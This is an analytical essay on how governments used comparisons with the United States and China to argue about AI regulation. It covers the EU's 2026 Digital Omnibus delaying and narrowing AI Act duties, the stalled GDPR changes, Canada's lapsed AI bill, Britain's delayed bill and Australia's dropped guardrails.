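On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" in two parts, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the duties to report cyber incidents. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two practical reasons for amending the AI Act. National governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce it, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late.

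The standards matter because regulators must presume that a company which follows them complies with the law. Without them, a company that sells hiring software has to decide for itself how much accuracy or human oversight is enough, and it may learn years later that a regulator disagrees. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write them and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026.

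The Commission therefore proposed that these duties start once it confirmed that standards and other help were available, or on a fixed date if that came first.

### America and China as rivals

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, argued for the delay at a summit in Berlin the day before the Commission published its plan. She said the AI Act created uncertainties that slowed innovation, that the United States and China were leading the AI race, and that Europe "cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate". *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) also quotes Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who supported the delay and wanted companies to build products first and then check carefully that they were safe.

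Le Hénanff's claim fits the delayed duties poorly. They cover software that sorts CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications, and American and Chinese companies must follow the same rules when they sell such software in Europe, so a delay helps them there too. European companies gain an advantage only if compliance costs them more than it costs their rivals, which is plausible for small firms, or if they spend the savings on products for sale abroad. Her point about uncertainty is stronger, because a company that doesn't know what the law requires may put off a product that would have complied.

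Conservative members of the European Parliament cited the AI race in asking for more than a delay. After the two lead committees approved the Parliament's position on the AI proposal, Piotr Müller, who followed it for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), said that being serious about "the global AI race" meant removing obligations that companies could not carry out in practice. The ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* does not identify those obligations, so readers cannot check whether they apply to companies in the race. Müller's colleague Assita Kanko warned that overly complex rules could leave Europe behind.

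Opponents of the package also cited the United States and China, but as a reason to keep safeguards. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties feared that American and Chinese companies would misuse a looser GDPR rule on training AI models with personal data, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The argument that loosening a safeguard helps rivals is plausible, because the companies that train the largest models are mostly American or Chinese and have the most use for Europeans' data. But the looser rule would also apply to European developers, so a critic would need to show that it would help them less.

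### The January hearing

On 26 January 2026, Commission officials defended both proposals before the Parliament's civil liberties committee. Andrews (*European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*) and Ermert (*Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*) report a mostly critical reception.

Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of the MEPs leading work on the AI proposal, treated the United States as a source of pressure. He said that many of the changes matched requests from large American technology companies, in some cases article by article. He asked whether European regulation would now stand only until powerful lobbies, or powerful countries outside the EU, questioned its benefit to them. Competitor comparisons usually concern whether Europe will fall behind, but McNamara was defending the EU's freedom to make its own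 rules.

Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, replied that the Commission had listened to European businesses and cited Draghi's report on competitiveness as a driving force. She had helped to negotiate the GDPR, and she said its record showed the danger of a fragmented approach and the need for legal certainty. Sean Heather had made the same complaint about uneven enforcement to Congress, but uneven enforcement is a better reason for clearer rules and a stronger central regulator than for fewer rules.

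Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish MEP, asked the Commission for a record of why it had decided to revise laws not yet fully in force. Such a record would help to settle whether European or American companies had shaped the text. The committees later rejected an amendment from Müller's group that would have required the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. McNamara's charge therefore remains hard to prove or refute. Matching wording is evidence that the Commission read the companies' proposals, but European companies may have asked for the same things.

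### What the Parliament and governments changed

Some MEPs had influenced the package before the Commission formally proposed it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* reported that five members of the liberal Renew group wrote a letter of protest on 12 November 2025. Two weeks later Irena Joveva (2025), a Slovenian signatory, told the Parliament she was glad the Commission had taken the letter into account. She supported removing duplication but said the Commission was using simplification as a guise for combining things that did not belong together.

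MEPs then replaced the Commission's movable start dates with fixed ones. They also wanted a shorter extension for marking AI-generated images, sound and text, to 2 November 2026 instead of 2 February 2027, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The final extension runs to 2 December 2026 and covers only systems already on the market before August 2026.

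The final law mostly delays or narrows duties, but it also adds two bans.

| Part of the AI Act | What the 2026 law did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | Moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 | Delayed |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028 | Delayed |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Moved the start from August to December 2026 | Delayed |
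| National schemes for supervised testing of new systems | Gave governments until August 2027 | Delayed |
| AI in machinery | Left it to machinery safety law, with equivalent protection | Narrowed |
| AI that counts as a safety component | Left out functions that only assist users or improve performance | Narrowed |
| Staff understanding of AI | Required supportive measures instead of a result | Weakened |
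| Registration in the EU's database | Required less information | Weakened |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Kept them and strengthened the EU's AI Office | Kept |
| Sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | Banned AI systems that make them, from December 2026 | Added |

The changed definition of safety components affects who has to comply. AI that detects people caught in a lift's doors is subject to the high-risk duties, but AI that only chooses the fastest route between floors is now exempt, provided that its failure could not hurt anyone. Under the European Union's regulation, this depends on the purpose that the provider has given the system, so a company has some influence over its own classification.

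The new bans cover general image generators as well as apps designed to undress people in photographs. A general generator is banned if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers may still build a model that can produce them, as long as they take precautions before selling it. The Parliament and governments thus added a new duty for AI companies to a law they had promoted as a way to lighten burdens. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, the new duty does not slow the training of better models.

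The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. On 16 June it approved the text agreed with national governments by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support fell from 89 to 65 per cent of those taking part, and most of the lost votes became abstentions. Some abstainers may have thought the law cut too much and others too little, but the totals don't show how many held each view.

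### Late standards or American pressure

The missing standards explain the longest delays well. The law postponed the duties that depended on them, and its official text gives their lateness as a reason. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies would otherwise have had to comply without the promised guidance, and some governments had not yet set up the authorities to supervise them.

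This explanation does not cover the narrower definition of a safety component or the looser staff-training requirements for companies, since neither depended on a standard. The law's stated reasons for these changes are the burden on companies, especially small ones, and the need for clarity. Comparisons with richer or faster rivals may have made politicians more willing to listen to complaints about paperwork, though businesses would have complained anyway.

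American pressure is the main competing explanation. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* named the United States as one source of pressure on the Commission when it published the plan. The EU made a trade agreement with the Trump administration in July 2025 that some MEPs thought lopsided. Trump continued to threaten tariffs afterward, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. A government can yield to such threats without believing that its rules hurt anyone.

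If Washington or the largest American developers had dictated the package, though, they would probably have sought relief from the duties on general-purpose models, which apply most directly to those developers. The package left those duties in place. American pressure may still have helped produce the package or affected its timing, but it does not explain well which duties changed.

European industry also wanted more than it got. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, asked in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) for a quick delay and then a separate review of problems facing makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software. Machinery makers won an exemption from overlapping rules. For other products, the law lets the Commission lift duplicated duties where existing safety law protects people equally well.

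Raposo, a critic of the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time. She has a point about the high-risk duties, which start later but are otherwise mostly the same. Fixed dates also removed the link between the duties and the standards. If the standards bodies are still late in the autumn of 2027, companies will have the same complaint and politicians will have a precedent for another delay.

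The package delayed the high-risk duties in the EU's AI law before they had started. The delay shows only that the EU was unprepared, and perhaps that it had asked too much, but an American witness might cite the package as Europe's admission that the law failed.

### The GDPR has changed less

By December 2026 the EU had amended the AI Act but not the GDPR, the older law that American opponents of regulation cite more often.

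The Commission had proposed that information might not count as personal data in some cases even if someone could use it to identify a person. For example, a company might receive medical records in which a hospital had replaced the names with codes. If the company could not work out who the patients were, it might not have to treat the records as personal data, even though the hospital held the key to the codes. The change would have removed many uses of data from the law. The EU's data-protection authorities warned that it could significantly narrow the concept of personal data. National governments refused the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition.

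Governments did accept other changes, which would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with added safeguards, and let websites measure their audiences without asking for consent. They rejected a single EU portal for reporting cyber incidents in favour of national ones, although a single portal would have removed some of the duplication the package was meant to reduce. The final negotiations could not begin because the Parliament had not yet settled its position.

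The Irish ministers who led the Council's work said the changes would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness. But governments kept the definition on which the rest of the GDPR depends, so concern about competitiveness had limits. Timing could instead explain the difference between the two laws. The AI Act had an August 2026 deadline that forced a decision, while the GDPR would continue to apply if politicians did nothing.

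Opponents could also point to people who used the law. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus*, published on the German news site netzpolitik.org in November 2026, described a study for the European Trade Union Institute which found that the proposal would weaken employees' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR to demand their records in disputes over their working conditions. The Commission had proposed the changes without fully assessing their likely effects, so neither side could cite an official estimate of what workers would lose or companies would save.

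### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government proposed an AI law in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, publish plain descriptions of the systems and notify a minister of serious harm. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so legislators could not tell which companies would have to comply.

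François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister and the bill's sponsor, was an early witness when the House of Commons industry committee began its hearings in September 2023. In letters to the committee that autumn, he offered to name seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and to align the bill more closely with the EU AI Act.

Academics and civil-society groups told the committee that the bill was too weak because it did not cover the federal government's own use of AI and its regulator would answer to the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The EU law, which covers public authorities, gave them a stricter precedent on government use. Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft appeared together in February 2024 and wanted a narrower bill. A company that sells in many countries can ask for rules that match Europe's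 even if it doesn't think they are good rules, because following one set is cheaper than following two.

The bill died along with the government's other unfinished bills when Parliament's session ended, not because members had rejected the European model. The committee began voting on individual clauses in 2024 but got stuck on the privacy half, including a plan for a new tribunal to hear appeals. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the session ended. An election followed in April.

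The more important comparison came five months after the bill died. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI in Mark Carney's new government, said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the United States and China had no desire to accept constraints. His remarks help to explain why the government did not bring back the same bill. Canada was also under American trade pressure, and that month it dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks. But the tax directly affected what American companies paid, while the AI law was no longer even a proposal.

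### Britain's promised bill

In August 2023 the British House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used foreign competition to argue for a narrow AI bill. It warned that the EU and the United States were already setting international standards and that their rules might become the default if Britain waited. The committee feared losing influence over rules, whereas American speakers usually fear losing a lead in technology. The Brussels effect gave Britain reason to fear losing that influence.

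In February 2024, a House of Lords committee advised Britain to develop its own approach instead of copying the EU, the United States or China. It thought that broad legislation aimed at large language models would be premature. The Conservative government of the time also wanted to understand the technology better before legislating.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, a much narrower safeguard than the EU law. The government said in its first legislative programme that it would seek to draw up such rules, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration.

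That report supports the explanation that ministers waited because of American pressure, or at least to avoid a quarrel. They had other reasons to wait, since they hoped to attract investment in data centres and were in a long dispute with musicians, writers and film-makers over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The British evidence therefore shows two concerns about the United States that are easy to confuse. A minister may think that American companies will overtake British ones, or may worry that the American government will retaliate. Better evidence about AI development would address only the first concern.

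### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. Developers and companies using the systems would have had to test them, manage risks, keep records and allow for human control. Officials offered three ways to impose the guardrails, from amending existing laws to passing a separate AI act, and discussed the EU and Canada as examples. Canada's AI bill died four months later, before Australia had decided what to do.

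In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee supported a separate AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Labor won the May 2025 election, but Ed Husic, the minister who had promoted mandatory guardrails, lost his post. In August, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left gaps. The government's December 2025 National AI Plan did not adopt them, and relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

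The best competing explanation is domestic. The guardrails lost their main sponsor, and economic advisers gave the Australian government a reason for restraint that did not depend on foreign competition. If consumer, privacy and discrimination law already cover most harm from AI, a separate law would add little. That argument is weakest for frontier models, because consumer law does not obviously cover their most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks.

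### Waiting and repeal

Politicians in these countries have used comparisons more clearly to justify waiting than to justify repeal, but they had little to repeal. Canada, Britain and Australia had proposals, and only the EU had a general AI law in force. Even there, the loudest demands for relief led to a delay and some narrower duties. In the United States, Colorado followed a similar pattern when it postponed its law, so the pattern is not limited to smaller countries.

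A country with a small market has another reason to wait. Suppose that Canada required an annual audit, the EU later chose a different kind, and the United States required none. A Canadian start-up selling in all three would pay for two audits, while a foreign developer might not launch in Canada at all. If Canada waited, it could copy whichever rule had become common. This argument holds even if regulation does not make a country fall behind. It also gives a government a reason to act once the larger markets have settled on a rule. Until then, the British committee's warning applies, because countries that wait have less say over what that rule will be.

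The EU's rules for hiring software start on 2 December 2027 unless politicians pass another law to stop them. Canada's minister, Britain's government and Australia's plan set no comparable date, so a safeguard there needs a new decision before it can take effect. Legislators who only want to wait for better evidence could pass the duty now with a distant start date, as the EU did. Opponents would then need the votes to delay it further.
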